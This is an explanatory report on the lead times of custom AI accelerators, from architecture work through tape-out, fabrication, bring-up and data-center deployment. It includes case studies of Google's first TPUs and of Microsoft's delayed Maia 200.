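# Design-to-deployment timelines for custom AI accelerators

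## The stages from chip definition to data center, and how long each takes

An AI accelerator is a chip specialized for the calculations that train or run AI models. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells its accelerators on the open market. A custom accelerator is designed by or for a single company, for use in its own data centers. The best-known families are Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. Many of these companies hire a design partner such as Broadcom, which turns the customer's architecture into a chip that a factory can make. The factory usually belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' chips). TSMC's most advanced processes in 2026 are called 3 nm and 2 nm, names that now refer to manufacturing generations rather than to any measurement on the chip.

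An accelerator's lead time runs from the start of work on it to its deployment, when it starts running real workloads in data centers. AI models change within months, so a chip with a long lead time may have to run workloads nobody planned for. A long lead time also delays any new hardware feature, including one that a government might require, because the feature has to wait for the next chip that can contain it.

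A custom AI accelerator usually takes two to four years, though the published figures cover different parts of the process. Olivia Wu, the technical lead of Meta's chip team, said in an interview published by Meta (2023) that the development cycle takes one and a half to two years, and sometimes four, but did not specify where the cycle ends. The analyst site XPU.pub (2026) counts at least two years from the start of design to deployment. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, gives 18 to 36 months for bringing a leading-edge chip to market, at a cost of well over $400 million, but presents the figure as common knowledge rather than a measurement. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), as quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*, says that hardware often reaches production two years after engineers projected its workloads.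 Several of these sources support the lower end of the range, but only Wu gives a figure of four years.

Cadence, the time between successive chip generations from the same maker, can be much shorter than lead time. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that three generations of Google's TPU reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, 13 months apart. A maker with a 13-month cadence and a three-year lead time has about three chips in progress at once (36 divided by 13), each at a different stage.

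### From workload study to tape-out

Architects begin by forecasting which AI models will matter when the chip arrives, then simulate how candidate designs would run them. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage at Google, where each design cycle produces hundreds of gigabytes of new simulation results. The team updates specifications and model assumptions every quarter, which can change a candidate's projected advantage over its predecessor by tens of percent. A senior architect may then need hours or days to work out why.

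One of their examples, Google's TPU 8i, shows how narrow these bets can be. It has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, up from 128 in the previous generation. In simulation, the extra memory helped only models that divide their work among fewer than 64 specialist sub-networks, and only when the answer had to arrive within two seconds. Google has to make such choices years before deployment, with billions of dollars at stake.

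These sources don't give a typical length for the workload study, which has no sharp end because the forecasts keep changing while engineers design the chip. The foundry must also supply a process design kit, the files and rules that describe to design software what the factory can make. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software, real design usually begins with version 0.5 of a kit, and production designs need version 1.0. For Intel's 18A process, lead customers received version 0.5 in March 2023 and version 1.0 came out in July 2024. Intel launched its first processors on 18A in January 2026, 34 months after version 0.5. Those are laptop processors, not accelerators, but any chip designed for a new process has to wait for that process to be ready. A 3 nm design avoids this delay because TSMC has shipped 3 nm chips since 2023.

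In the next stage, logic design, engineers describe the chip's behavior in code, at the level of registers and the operations between them (register-transfer level, or RTL). Wong and colleagues put custom logic, written from scratch, at 20 to 30% of a typical large chip. The rest comes from licensed or reused blocks, such as memory controllers and the circuits that connect to other chips. Logic design needs a settled architecture, but in practice engineers start on the stable blocks while architects are still deciding on the others.

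Verification overlaps almost entirely with logic design, so that engineers can find errors while they are still cheap to fix. According to Wong and colleagues, it takes up to 70% of the total effort on a project. Engineers run millions of randomly generated inputs through a simulation of the chip and compare the outputs with a reference. For some critical parts they use mathematical proof, which covers every possible input but doesn't scale to large blocks. About 90% of the test cases finish quickly, but the rest can take weeks of specially written tests.

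When the tests meet their targets and no serious fault remains open, the team freezes the code. After this design freeze, engineers can still correct faults, but each correction goes through a formal change procedure and fresh checks. They can't add new features, so the deadline for adding one is the freeze, which falls well before tape-out.

Software teams load the chip's design onto an emulator, a large array of reprogrammable chips that imitates the new chip at around 50 megahertz. This is far slower than the real chip but about a thousand times faster than software simulation, and fast enough to start an operating system. Drivers and firmware (the low-level code that runs on the chip's own controllers) can therefore be largely ready before any chip exists.

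Physical design turns the frozen code into a layout. Software translates the code into logic gates, and engineers decide where the large blocks sit, place millions of small cells between them, and route the wires for signals, power and the clock. Each step often forces changes to an earlier one, so the team repeats them many times. For example, a signal that arrives too late may need a larger gate, which displaces its neighbors. Trial layouts start before the code is frozen, but the final layout can't start until afterward. Final checks confirm that the layout matches the logic, obeys the foundry's rules (the manuals exceed a thousand pages) and meets its timing across the expected range of temperature and voltage. The team then sends the layout file to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

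Little public data exists on how long each design stage takes. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months, and often longer, as typical for all the design stages of an advanced chip together. OpenAI's Jalapeño, the subject of the article, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months.

### From tape-out to first silicon

The foundry first makes a mask set, the patterned plates that print the chip's layers. Light blurs at this scale, so software distorts the patterns in advance to make them print correctly. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) puts the cost of a 2 nm mask set above $30 million. Every design needs its own set, so companies spend heavily on verification.

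Next, the factory fabricates the wafers, silicon disks that each carry many copies of the chip, in thousands of sequential steps. Wong and colleagues' overview of the stages says this takes three to four months, but their account of prototypes has the first chips arriving 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, which should also include mask making. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on which parts of chip development can speed up, cites 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association figures that are closer to the longer estimate: about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. For 3 nm or 2 nm, three to five months is the safer assumption. A customer can save several weeks by paying extra for a "hot lot", a batch that gets priority at each machine.

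Large accelerators then need advanced packaging. A lithography machine can print a die of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, so designers who want more computing power join several dies, known as chiplets, in one package. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and feed data to the processor much faster than memory elsewhere on the board could. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts the dies and memory on a shared layer of fine wiring. Packaging cannot begin until both have arrived.

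Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, an early 2026 newsletter report based on unnamed industry sources, gives four to six months for fabrication and packaging together. Subtracting the wafer time leaves about one or two months for packaging, though the ranges are too wide for this to be a reliable estimate. After packaging, the company has first silicon, the first manufactured samples of its chip.

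### From first silicon to the data center

Bring-up is the work of powering on those samples, finding faults and getting software to run on them. Engineers attach instruments to individual pins, compare the chip's behavior with the simulations and work around whatever faults they can in firmware. If a fault has no workaround, the team must order a respin, a corrected version of the chip that needs some or all of its masks remade. A small repair may change only the upper wiring layers, but a larger one sends the team back through logic design, verification and physical design. Either way, manufacturing the corrected wafers adds weeks or months.

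According to Wong and colleagues, the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and most teams allow time for further versions, or respins. Wang cites a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group in which 14% of chip projects succeeded with first silicon and 75% ran late. The respondents judged their own projects, a vendor sponsored the survey, and it covered every kind of chip, so the percentages may not carry over to accelerators. Still, they suggest that a plan that leaves no time for a second version is optimistic.

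Wang distinguishes bring-up from production test and qualification, which people often treat as part of it. In bring-up, engineers check whether the design works. In production test, they check each chip for manufacturing defects, and this continues for as long as the chip is made. In qualification, they check whether the chips will last, running them hot to expose early failures. This takes 72 to 168 hours on average, according to Wong and colleagues, and up to 1,000 hours where reliability is critical, as in aircraft and cars. A week of this testing is a small part of a two-year program, but finding the cause of a failure and fixing it takes much longer.

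After qualification, the company can start volume production. These wafers take as long to make as the first ones did, and the company must have reserved the capacity in advance. Culpium's sources say that TSMC's customers pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. Fabrication and packaging take another four to six months, so a company has to decide how many chips it wants up to a year before they arrive. On a tight schedule, it has to decide before anyone has seen the chip work.

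Finished accelerators go onto boards and into racks with processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Engineers can do much of this work before the chips arrive, because they know the chip's size, power draw and connections by tape-out. Final testing of the whole system and deployment both require real chips, and deployment also requires a building with enough electricity.

Meta (2024) reports that its second MTIA chip went from first silicon to serving production models in 16 regions in less than nine months. Meta had built a new rack for it, holding up to 72 accelerators, but the chip could run code written for its predecessor, and the existing software handled live traffic within days. The chip was also easier to make than most current accelerators because it used a single 5 nm die and ordinary off-package memory instead of HBM. A first-generation chip with new software and HBM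 would probably take longer.

### What more engineers and better tools can shorten

All the work before tape-out is on information, so more engineers, more computers or better software can speed it up, within limits. Kushnir and colleagues aim to halve the time architects spend setting up and analyzing simulations. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that Google's machine-learning system produced TPU floorplans (the arrangement of large blocks on the chip) in hours instead of months. Other researchers dispute how much better that system is than its rivals, and Goldie and colleagues wrote their paper to answer them. Whoever is right, the floorplan is only one of many steps in designing a chip.

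Wang gives a simple formula for how such gains affect the whole schedule. If each stage takes a share w of the original time and now runs s times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is the sum of w/s over all the stages, plus a small allowance for managing the new tools. In a hypothetical chip project, Wang assigns 15% of the time to specification and logic design, 35% to verification, 20% to physical design, 20% to manufacturing and 10% to work on finished chips. The middle scenario makes logic design four times faster and verification twice as fast, with smaller gains elsewhere and an allowance of 3%. The project ends up only 32% shorter. Even if all design work took no time, the 30% of the original schedule spent on manufacturing and finished chips would remain. The shares are Wang's assumptions, not measurements, but the formula works for any shares.

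Manufacturing is harder to speed up this way because the steps are physical and most must happen in sequence. Wang cites a report from Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys, a maker of design software, of computing mask patterns 40 to 60 times faster, but notes that this does not make the wafers move any faster. Hot lots help one customer by delaying others. They work for a few prototype wafers but make no sense for a full production run.

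A case from 2025 shows roughly how much of the schedule manufacturing takes up. In April, a US export ban led Nvidia to cancel its orders for the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, and give up its reserved production slots. When the US government promised in July to allow sales again, the design was finished and had already been in mass production. Even so, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to OODA Loop. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC had meanwhile given the production lines to other customers. If fabrication and packaging take four to six months, the other three to five would be spent waiting for capacity and materials.

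Queues have grown since. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that 3 nm wafers were probably the tightest constraint, because all the main accelerator families were moving to that process in the same year. They estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC must build more cleanrooms before it can install more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expected supply to fall short of demand for two years. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported that expansion was running two to three months ahead of expectations, but in September Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, still found 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity short.

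The trade press also uses "lead time" more narrowly, for the wait between ordering wafers and receiving them. Tsai (2026) reported in June, in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year*, that this wait exceeded twelve months for 3 nm.

Memory was next on Chiam and colleagues' list. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is heading toward four with the HBM4 generation. Memory makers also now have less reason to expand HBM output, because ordinary memory has become about as profitable. Packaging looked easier in March, but by autumn packaging machines took up to eight months to deliver, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. In early December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* added optical components and printed circuit boards to the list of shortages.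 A design team can do little about these shortages once its chip has taped out. It can order early instead, but that means committing money to a chip that may still change.

### Four clocks and an invented schedule

Three of the figures above are "nine months": OpenAI's for Jalapeño, Meta's for its second MTIA chip and Nvidia's for the H20. They time three different things. Jalapeño's nine months stop at tape-out, MTIA's start at first silicon, and the H20's contain no design work at all. Announcements are easier to compare once the reader knows which of four clocks is running:

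- **Design start to tape-out.** Typically 18 to 24 months. "Design start" is itself loose, since a company may count from the workload study, from the first architecture work or from the first line of RTL.
- **Tape-out to first silicon.** Two to three months at the fast end, and four to six at the normal pace of fabrication and packaging.
- **First silicon to volume production.** This covers bring-up, qualification and any respins, so it varies the most.
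- **Design start to deployment.** The whole lead time, including the months that production chips spend in the factory and then in rack assembly.

"Volume production" is also easy to misread, because an announcement that a chip has "entered production" may come several months before the first production unit exists. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in 2022 that 3 nm mass production would begin in the second half of that year but that revenue would not appear until the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take so long to finish. SemiAnalysis also distinguished the start of production from shipment.

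The schedule below is hypothetical. It follows a 3 nm accelerator with HBM through two versions of the same program, which differ only in the time from design start to tape-out. One version takes nine months, and the other takes 21, the middle of the typical range. Fabrication and packaging take five months each time, the middle of Culpium's range, and the company pays for capacity six months before production wafers start. The three months for bring-up and qualification and the two months for rack integration are assumptions.

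| Event | Fast design (month) | Ordinary design (month) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture work starts | 0 | 0 |
| Tape-out | 9 | 21 |
| Company pays for production capacity | 11 | 23 |
| First silicon arrives, packaged | 14 | 26 |
| Production wafers start | 17 | 29 |
| First production chips leave packaging | 22 | 34 |
| Chips run real workloads in racks | 24 | 36 |

The fast team cuts the design time before tape-out by 57%, which shortens the lead time to the data center by a third, to two years. The company pays for its production wafers three months before it has a working sample. The schedule allows ten months from first silicon to deployment, slightly more than Meta needed for its simpler chip.

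Several things could change the 24-month total. Counting a six-month workload study as part of the program raises it to 30. If the company trusts the design enough to start production wafers as soon as first silicon arrives, it saves the three months of bring-up but risks having to scrap the wafers if a fault turns up. If bring-up finds a fault at month 17 that requires a respin with new masks but little redesign, corrected samples take another five months and testing them takes one more. Production wafers then start at month 23 and the chips reach racks at month 30, provided the foundry still has capacity.

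Wang calculates the expected time to delivery as the time for a faultless first pass, plus the probability of each setback multiplied by the delay it causes. If the survey's 14% success rate is accurate, the chance of needing a corrected version is 86%. Multiplying that by the six-month delay adds about five months, which brings the fast program's expected lead time to about 29 months.

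## Google's first TPU, deployed in 15 months

Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). Custom chips usually take several years, according to a Google blog post, *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017).

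Google had considered special hardware for neural networks since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran at almost no cost on spare capacity in its data centers. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers to run the speech models on CPUs. It started a high-priority project to build a chip for running trained models (inference), with a target of ten times the cost-performance of a GPU.

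### Where the 15 months start and stop

The 15 months run from the start of the project in 2014 until the chip was running in a data center, according to the team's conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). In that time, the team invented the architecture and compiler, then designed, built, tested and deployed the hardware.

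The start date is slightly uncertain. Norman Jouppi, the project's technical lead, puts it in late 2013 in a talk, *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025). The team began with FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and dropped them because they performed no better than GPUs. These accounts don't make clear whether the 15 months include that work. In *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, published in May, Jouppi (2016) wrote that TPUs had been running in Google's data centers for more than a year, so the project took less than 20 months even if work began in October 2013.

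The 15 months end at first real use, which may have come well before large-scale use. According to the same 2016 post, the team had applications running at speed in data centers within 22 days of the first tested silicon, but Google hasn't published how many chips were running by then.

If the project began around New Year 2014, the 15 months ended around the start of April 2015. Subtracting the 22 days and about three months for fabrication puts tape-out in roughly early December 2014, about 11 months after the start. That fits Jouppi's recollection that the chip was in fabrication in late 2014.

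The 15-month schedule also left no time for a respin. Jouppi told The Next Platform, in *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture*, that Google shipped the first silicon with no bug fixes or mask changes, even though it was still hiring designers and verification engineers during the project. Few chip projects succeed with first silicon, and one respin would have added at least three months of fabrication.

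### The choices that saved time

Google put the TPU on a card that fit into a hard-disk slot in its existing servers. The card used PCIe, the standard connection for add-in hardware. Jouppi and colleagues say they chose this design to reduce the chance of delaying deployment. The design removed most of the rack integration stage, because Google didn't have to develop a new server or cooling system. But it also made the chip depend on a fairly slow link to the server's CPU. Communication over that link took between 11% and 76% as long as the TPU's own computation, depending on the application.

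The first TPU received its instructions from the host server instead of fetching them from memory, as most processors do. This made the hardware easier to design and debug, which shortened logic design, verification and bring-up. The chip had only about a dozen instructions, and its control circuits took up 2% of the die. Because the link to the host was slow, each instruction had to trigger a lot of work, and the chip couldn't choose between branches of a program by itself. Google doesn't report separately how much this design reduced the chip's speed.

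Limiting the chip to inference simplified the architecture and the logic. A trained model can usually run on 8-bit whole numbers, while training at the time needed floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range. An 8-bit multiplier can use a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. An inference chip also doesn't have to store the intermediate results that training needs. Google bought GPUs for training.

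The 28 nm manufacturing process probably also saved time, since designers using a mature process don't have to wait for the foundry's design kit, although Jouppi and colleagues don't list it among their time-savers. The process wasn't obsolete. Nvidia's K80, the GPU that Google was deploying at the time, also used 28 nm, and Intel's competing Haswell CPU used 22 nm. Google doesn't say how much performance a newer process would have added. The TPU's die was less than half the size of Haswell's, so the designers weren't short of space.

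The TPU ran at 700 MHz, compared with 2,300 MHz for Haswell. A slower clock gives signals more time to cross the chip, so physical design needs fewer rounds of timing repairs. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that with more time they might have raised the clock speed by 50%. In their performance model, this increase made almost no difference because four of the six main applications spent much of their time waiting for memory.

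The short schedule hurt the TPU most in memory bandwidth. The chip read its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from DDR3 memory at 34 gigabytes per second, while each K80 die had 160. The TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second across the six applications, 23% of its peak. With more than 15 months, the team could have designed an interface for GDDR5, the graphics memory on the K80. They calculated that this would have made the chip 3.9 times as fast on Google's actual workload, or 3.2 times after counting communication with the host. The die would have grown by about 10%, though a smaller on-chip buffer could have offset that, and a server with four TPUs would have drawn about 900 watts instead of 861.

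HBM would have been a bigger step because it would have added advanced packaging to the schedule. Cost was also part of the decision not to use it. Jouppi told The Next Platform that HBM might be "a little extreme" for an inference chip, which had to be cheap and low-power.

To meet the schedule, the designers also left out some smaller features, including circuits that skip multiplications by zero and many energy-saving features. At 10% load, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power, compared with 56% for Haswell. The designers chose a 24-megabyte on-chip buffer partly to simplify the compiler. After 18 months of deployment, better software had cut the largest application's needs to 14 megabytes.

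Google could accept these compromises because the alternatives were so slow. On Google's actual workload, the TPU was 15 times as fast as a K80 die and 29 times as fast as a Haswell. The comparison excludes Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs, which lacked the error protection Google required, so the margin over the best GPU of the day was probably smaller. Still, a chip with a lead close to that size can be three times slower than it could have been and be worth deploying.

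### Training, HBM and links between chips

By late 2014, while the first TPU was being fabricated, Google had realized that training was holding back its models. According to Jouppi, many people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. The team decided to build one anyway, along with a supercomputer to put it in. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) reports that the resulting chip, TPUv2, was in use around 2017. This was two to three years after the decision, roughly twice as long as the first chip took.

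TPUv2 required extra work at every stage. Training uses more memory and moves more data than inference, so the chip needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Researchers wanted to try new training methods, so the designers replaced a fixed-function part of the first chip with a general-purpose vector unit, which meant more logic to write and verify. A single TPUv2 would have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models, so Google gave each chip four links of 500 gigabits per second and joined 256 chips into one machine. TPUv2 was no longer a drop-in card, and the team had to get racks of connected chips working together. Google hasn't published how much of the additional time each change took.

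The team was small, and Norrie and colleagues describe a day saved in development as a day gained in deployment. They sorted their goals into those where the chip had to excel and those where it only had to work, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*. Building quickly was in the first group. Jouppi's rule for TPUv2 was not to invent anything more than necessary:

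- The designers started from a conventional vector processor, a type for which compiler methods had existed for decades, and added matrix operations to it.
- They let the compiler schedule instructions and manage on-chip memory, in place of hardware such as caches that is harder to design.
- Software handled transfers between chips in much the same way as transfers to HBM.
- The number format, bfloat16, matched one that Google's software already used for storage, so models could train on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs with the same results.
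- Air cooling got the machine into service faster than liquid cooling would have.

TPUv3 was an even more cautious project. Jouppi recalls that most of the engineers were busy with TPUv2's bring-up, so the team could make only limited changes to the logic. They kept the 16 nm process, doubled the number of matrix units, raised the clock from 700 to 940 MHz and doubled the HBM capacity. In Norrie and colleagues' tests, each chip ran about 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor. The full system had about ten times the performance of the TPUv2 system, mostly because it used 1,024 chips and liquid cooling.

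### Announcement and availability since then

*A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) reports that TPUv4 was in production on a very large scale from 2020. For recent generations, Google has published the dates of announcement and general availability, when cloud customers can rent the chips as a regular product. It hasn't published when design began, so the time from design to deployment is unknown for these chips.

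| TPU | Announced | Generally available |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | April 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
| 8t and 8i (eighth generation) | April 2026 | Not by mid-November 2026 |
| 8tx and 8i Max (eighth generation) | November 9, 2026 | Not by mid-November 2026 |

Google unveiled Ironwood at its April 2025 cloud conference (Marini, 2025, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*). In early November it promised general availability "soon", according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Ironwood ready for general availability* (2025). Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* record the release almost five months later, nearly a year after the announcement. By contrast, Google used its first TPU for more than a year before announcing it. Neither gap measures development time, and Google may run a new TPU on its own work before customers can rent it.

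Quartz (2026) reported in April that Google's TPU 8t, for training, and TPU 8i, for inference, would arrive later in the year. On November 12, Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* still listed both as "coming soon", along with the newer 8tx and 8i Max. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), Google counts four new TPU systems in a single year, but they contain only two chip designs. The 8tx uses the 8t's silicon with a different host processor, and the 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. Such variants can be ready within months because they skip most of the stages before tape-out.

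### The same pace on a present-day chip

If a team today matched the first TPU's estimated 11 months to tape-out on a 3 nm chip with HBM, fabrication and packaging would take about five more months, so first silicon would arrive around month 16. If applications were running within a month of that, as Google's were, the total lead time would be about 17 months, close to the original 15.

Large-scale deployment would come ten months after first silicon, as in the hypothetical 3 nm schedule, so it would fall in month 26 even without a respin.

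Eleven months is optimistic for a chip of this kind. The first TPU reached tape-out quickly because it left out things that a large training or inference system now needs. Ironwood, for example, runs in groups of up to 9,216 liquid-cooled chips, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. A new accelerator also has to compete with Nvidia's current products and other custom chips, so its designers can't easily accept memory that makes it three times slower. The total is three years at the ordinary design pace, and SemiAnalysis puts the general figure for large-scale deployment at four.

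Fifteen months is a fair benchmark for a simple inference card on a mature process, if the first silicon works and the timeline is measured only to first use. For a 3 nm accelerator with HBM, two years to large-scale deployment would be fast.

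## Microsoft's Maia 200 and the effect of late design changes

Microsoft planned to deploy its second AI accelerator, Maia 200, in 2025, but the chip only reached its first data center around January 2026. People who worked on it blamed the delay partly on features that OpenAI requested late in the design. Microsoft declined to comment on that account, but says it went from first silicon to a first data center rack in less than half the time of comparable programs.

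### Maia 100 and the change in workload

Microsoft started developing its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2019, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell*. It announced the chip at its Ignite conference in November 2023, as SemiAnalysis reported at the time. The time from the start of development to the announcement, rather than to deployment, was roughly four to five years.

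The Decoder's article summarizes a June 2025 report by the news site The Information, based on unnamed people involved in Microsoft's chip design. They said Microsoft first intended Maia 100 for image processing, and the boom in large language models came while the chip was in development. In mid-2025 none of Microsoft's AI services ran on Maia 100, according to another summary of the report, BeBeez's *Microsoft delays production of Maia 100 AI chip to 2026* (2025).

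Image processing and text generation need different chips because they use memory differently. A typical image network slides the same small filter across a picture. On a grid of 56 by 56 positions, the chip fetches each of the filter's weights once and uses it 3,136 times. A language model writing a single reply uses each weight about once per token (a word or part of a word) and must fetch it again for the next. An accelerator balanced for images can therefore spend most of its time waiting for memory when it generates text.

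Maia 200 performs over 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 7 trillion bytes per second from its HBM, according to Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*. That is about 700 operations for each byte read. Each 8-bit weight needs only two operations per reply, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip has to work on around 350 replies at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. This estimate ignores on-chip memory and the data stored for each conversation. Maia 200's successor, Maia 300, has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth but at most 36% more computing power, according to Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*. It can therefore keep its arithmetic units busy with fewer than 200 replies at once.

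Microsoft gives a different history of Maia 100, saying in a 2024 description that workloads such as Copilot, its AI assistant, had informed the chip's design. Both accounts could be true if the company changed its plans partway through. But a chip that was ready to show in November 2023 must have been designed months earlier, so Microsoft could more easily have applied lessons from Copilot to the chip's software and racks than to its circuits.

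### One chip with two names

The Information reported that Microsoft planned to deploy three more inference chips, code-named Braga, Braga-R and Clea, in 2025, 2026 and 2027. On June 27, 2025, the publication reported that Braga was at least six months late and that mass production had moved from 2025 to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports*.

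Braga and Maia 200 are almost certainly the same chip, although some coverage treats them as separate. *Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap*, an article on the investor site GuruFocus, calls Braga the "follow-up" to Maia 200. But BeBeez's summary said before the release that Braga would probably be named Maia 200. After the release, XPU.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200* (2026) and Prickett Morgan's *Microsoft Takes On Other Clouds With "Braga" Maia 200 AI Compute Engines* (2026) both identified Maia 200 as Braga. GuruFocus also reports that Maia 200 slipped from 2025 to 2026, the same delay Reuters reports for Braga.

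The date when Microsoft finished the design is less certain. The best available date is June 2025, from a GuruFocus article apparently written in early July 2025, which says that Braga "wrapped up design last month", six months late. But the article confuses the chip's names and doesn't specify whether the design had reached its freeze or tape-out.

Fabrication and packaging usually take four to six months, so a June tape-out would have produced first silicon between October and December. That leaves one to four months before January 26, 2026, when Microsoft announced that the chip was in its data center near Des Moines, Iowa. This schedule is possible, but it leaves no time for a respin. It also leaves too little time to test the first samples and then make production wafers, so Microsoft either started those wafers early or filled its first racks from an early batch. A tape-out later than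 June would make the January date very hard to meet.

It is also unclear how much work the chips were doing in January. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) said they were still on their way to Iowa, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they were already running Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Use of Maia 200 was still spreading in October, about nine months after the first deployment. Peddie wrote that month that the chip ran Copilot, and that GitHub Copilot and Foundry, Microsoft's service for businesses that build on AI models, would follow by the end of the year.

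| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Work on Maia 100 starts | The Information's unnamed sources |
| November 2023 | Microsoft announces Maia 100 | Public announcement |
| 2025 | Planned deployment of Maia 200 (Braga) | The Information's unnamed sources |
| June 2025 | Microsoft finishes Maia 200's design, six months late | GuruFocus, weak evidence |
| January 2026 | Microsoft announces Maia 200 and its deployment in Iowa | Public announcement |
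| 2027 | Planned production deployment of Maia 300 | Public announcement |

### Why a late feature takes so long

Features that OpenAI requested made the chip unstable in simulations and set the project back several months, according to BeBeez. TechSpot, which also summarized The Information's report, adds that the requests came late in development. Neither outlet names the features.

A hypothetical request for a new number format shows how the work can spread. In Dighe and Levin (2026), *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, two Microsoft executives describe a chip built from many copies of one small unit, called a tile. Each tile has a circuit that multiplies 8-, 6- and 4-bit numbers and another that converts numbers before multiplication. Other hardware converts formats as data moves between memory and the tiles. A new format could require changes to all of these parts:

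1. Logic designers rewrite the affected circuits and any connections whose width or timing has changed.
2. Verification engineers test the new format, then rerun the old tests, because the earlier results apply to code that no longer exists. They also have to test the format in combination with the chip's other features.
3. Layout engineers make room for the extra circuits. The tile repeats across the chip, so even a small addition takes up space many times over. Larger tiles push other blocks aside and lengthen the wires between them.
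4. Signals on the longer wires arrive later, so engineers repeat the timing checks and repairs.
5. Software teams update the simulator, compiler and firmware, and load the revised design onto the emulator.

Suppose a new feature takes four weeks to design and test. If architects add it at the start, it may not delay the chip at all, because other teams are still working on their own blocks. If they add it when the layout is nearly complete, the project might need another six weeks to repeat verification and eight to repair the layout and timing. Tape-out has to wait for the slowest block, so it would slip by 18 weeks. These figures are assumptions, but they show how one late request could delay a chip by several months.

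A new feature can also break a block that nobody has edited. On Maia 200, hundreds of tiles and data-movement engines share an on-chip network. If a new feature sends more data through that network, a buffer that had room in earlier tests may fill up. One block then waits for space while another waits for the first to finish, and the simulation hangs. Engineers have to trace the fault through blocks they had considered finished. The accounts of Braga don't explain what "unstable" meant, but this kind of failure would fit.

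Microsoft's managers nevertheless kept the original deadline for freezing the design, according to The Decoder. BeBeez reports that the pressure led as many as a fifth of the staff on some chip teams to leave. The extra work remained, and the engineers who left were probably among those who best understood the blocks that needed repair. Mass production still slipped by at least six months. The outlets also list staff shortages as a cause, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from OpenAI's requests alone.

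Refusing the requests would have been risky too, since Microsoft could have ended up with another chip designed for the wrong workload. Suppose Maia 200 would have been competitive for 36 months if it had arrived on time, and that the end of that period depends only on rivals' schedules. A six-month delay leaves 30 months, so the new features have to make the chip at least 20% more useful to justify the wait. If the original period is only 24 months, they have to make it 33% more useful. Nvidia's yearly releases make the shorter period more realistic.

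Microsoft could also have postponed the features until Braga-R or handled some of them in software. Maia 200's tiles include a programmable vector processor, and software controls what stays in on-chip memory, so engineers can adapt the chip to some new models after the design freeze. Calculations in a number format that the multiplication circuits don't support would run more slowly in software, or the numbers would need to be converted first.

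Maia 300 may make late changes easier to contain. It has four computing chiplets and separate chiplets for control and for moving data in and out (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). Engineers could change one chiplet without redoing the layout of the others, provided the connections between them stay the same. Any such benefit may be incidental, since Peddie gives bandwidth, connectivity and cost as the reasons for the separate memory and input-output dies.

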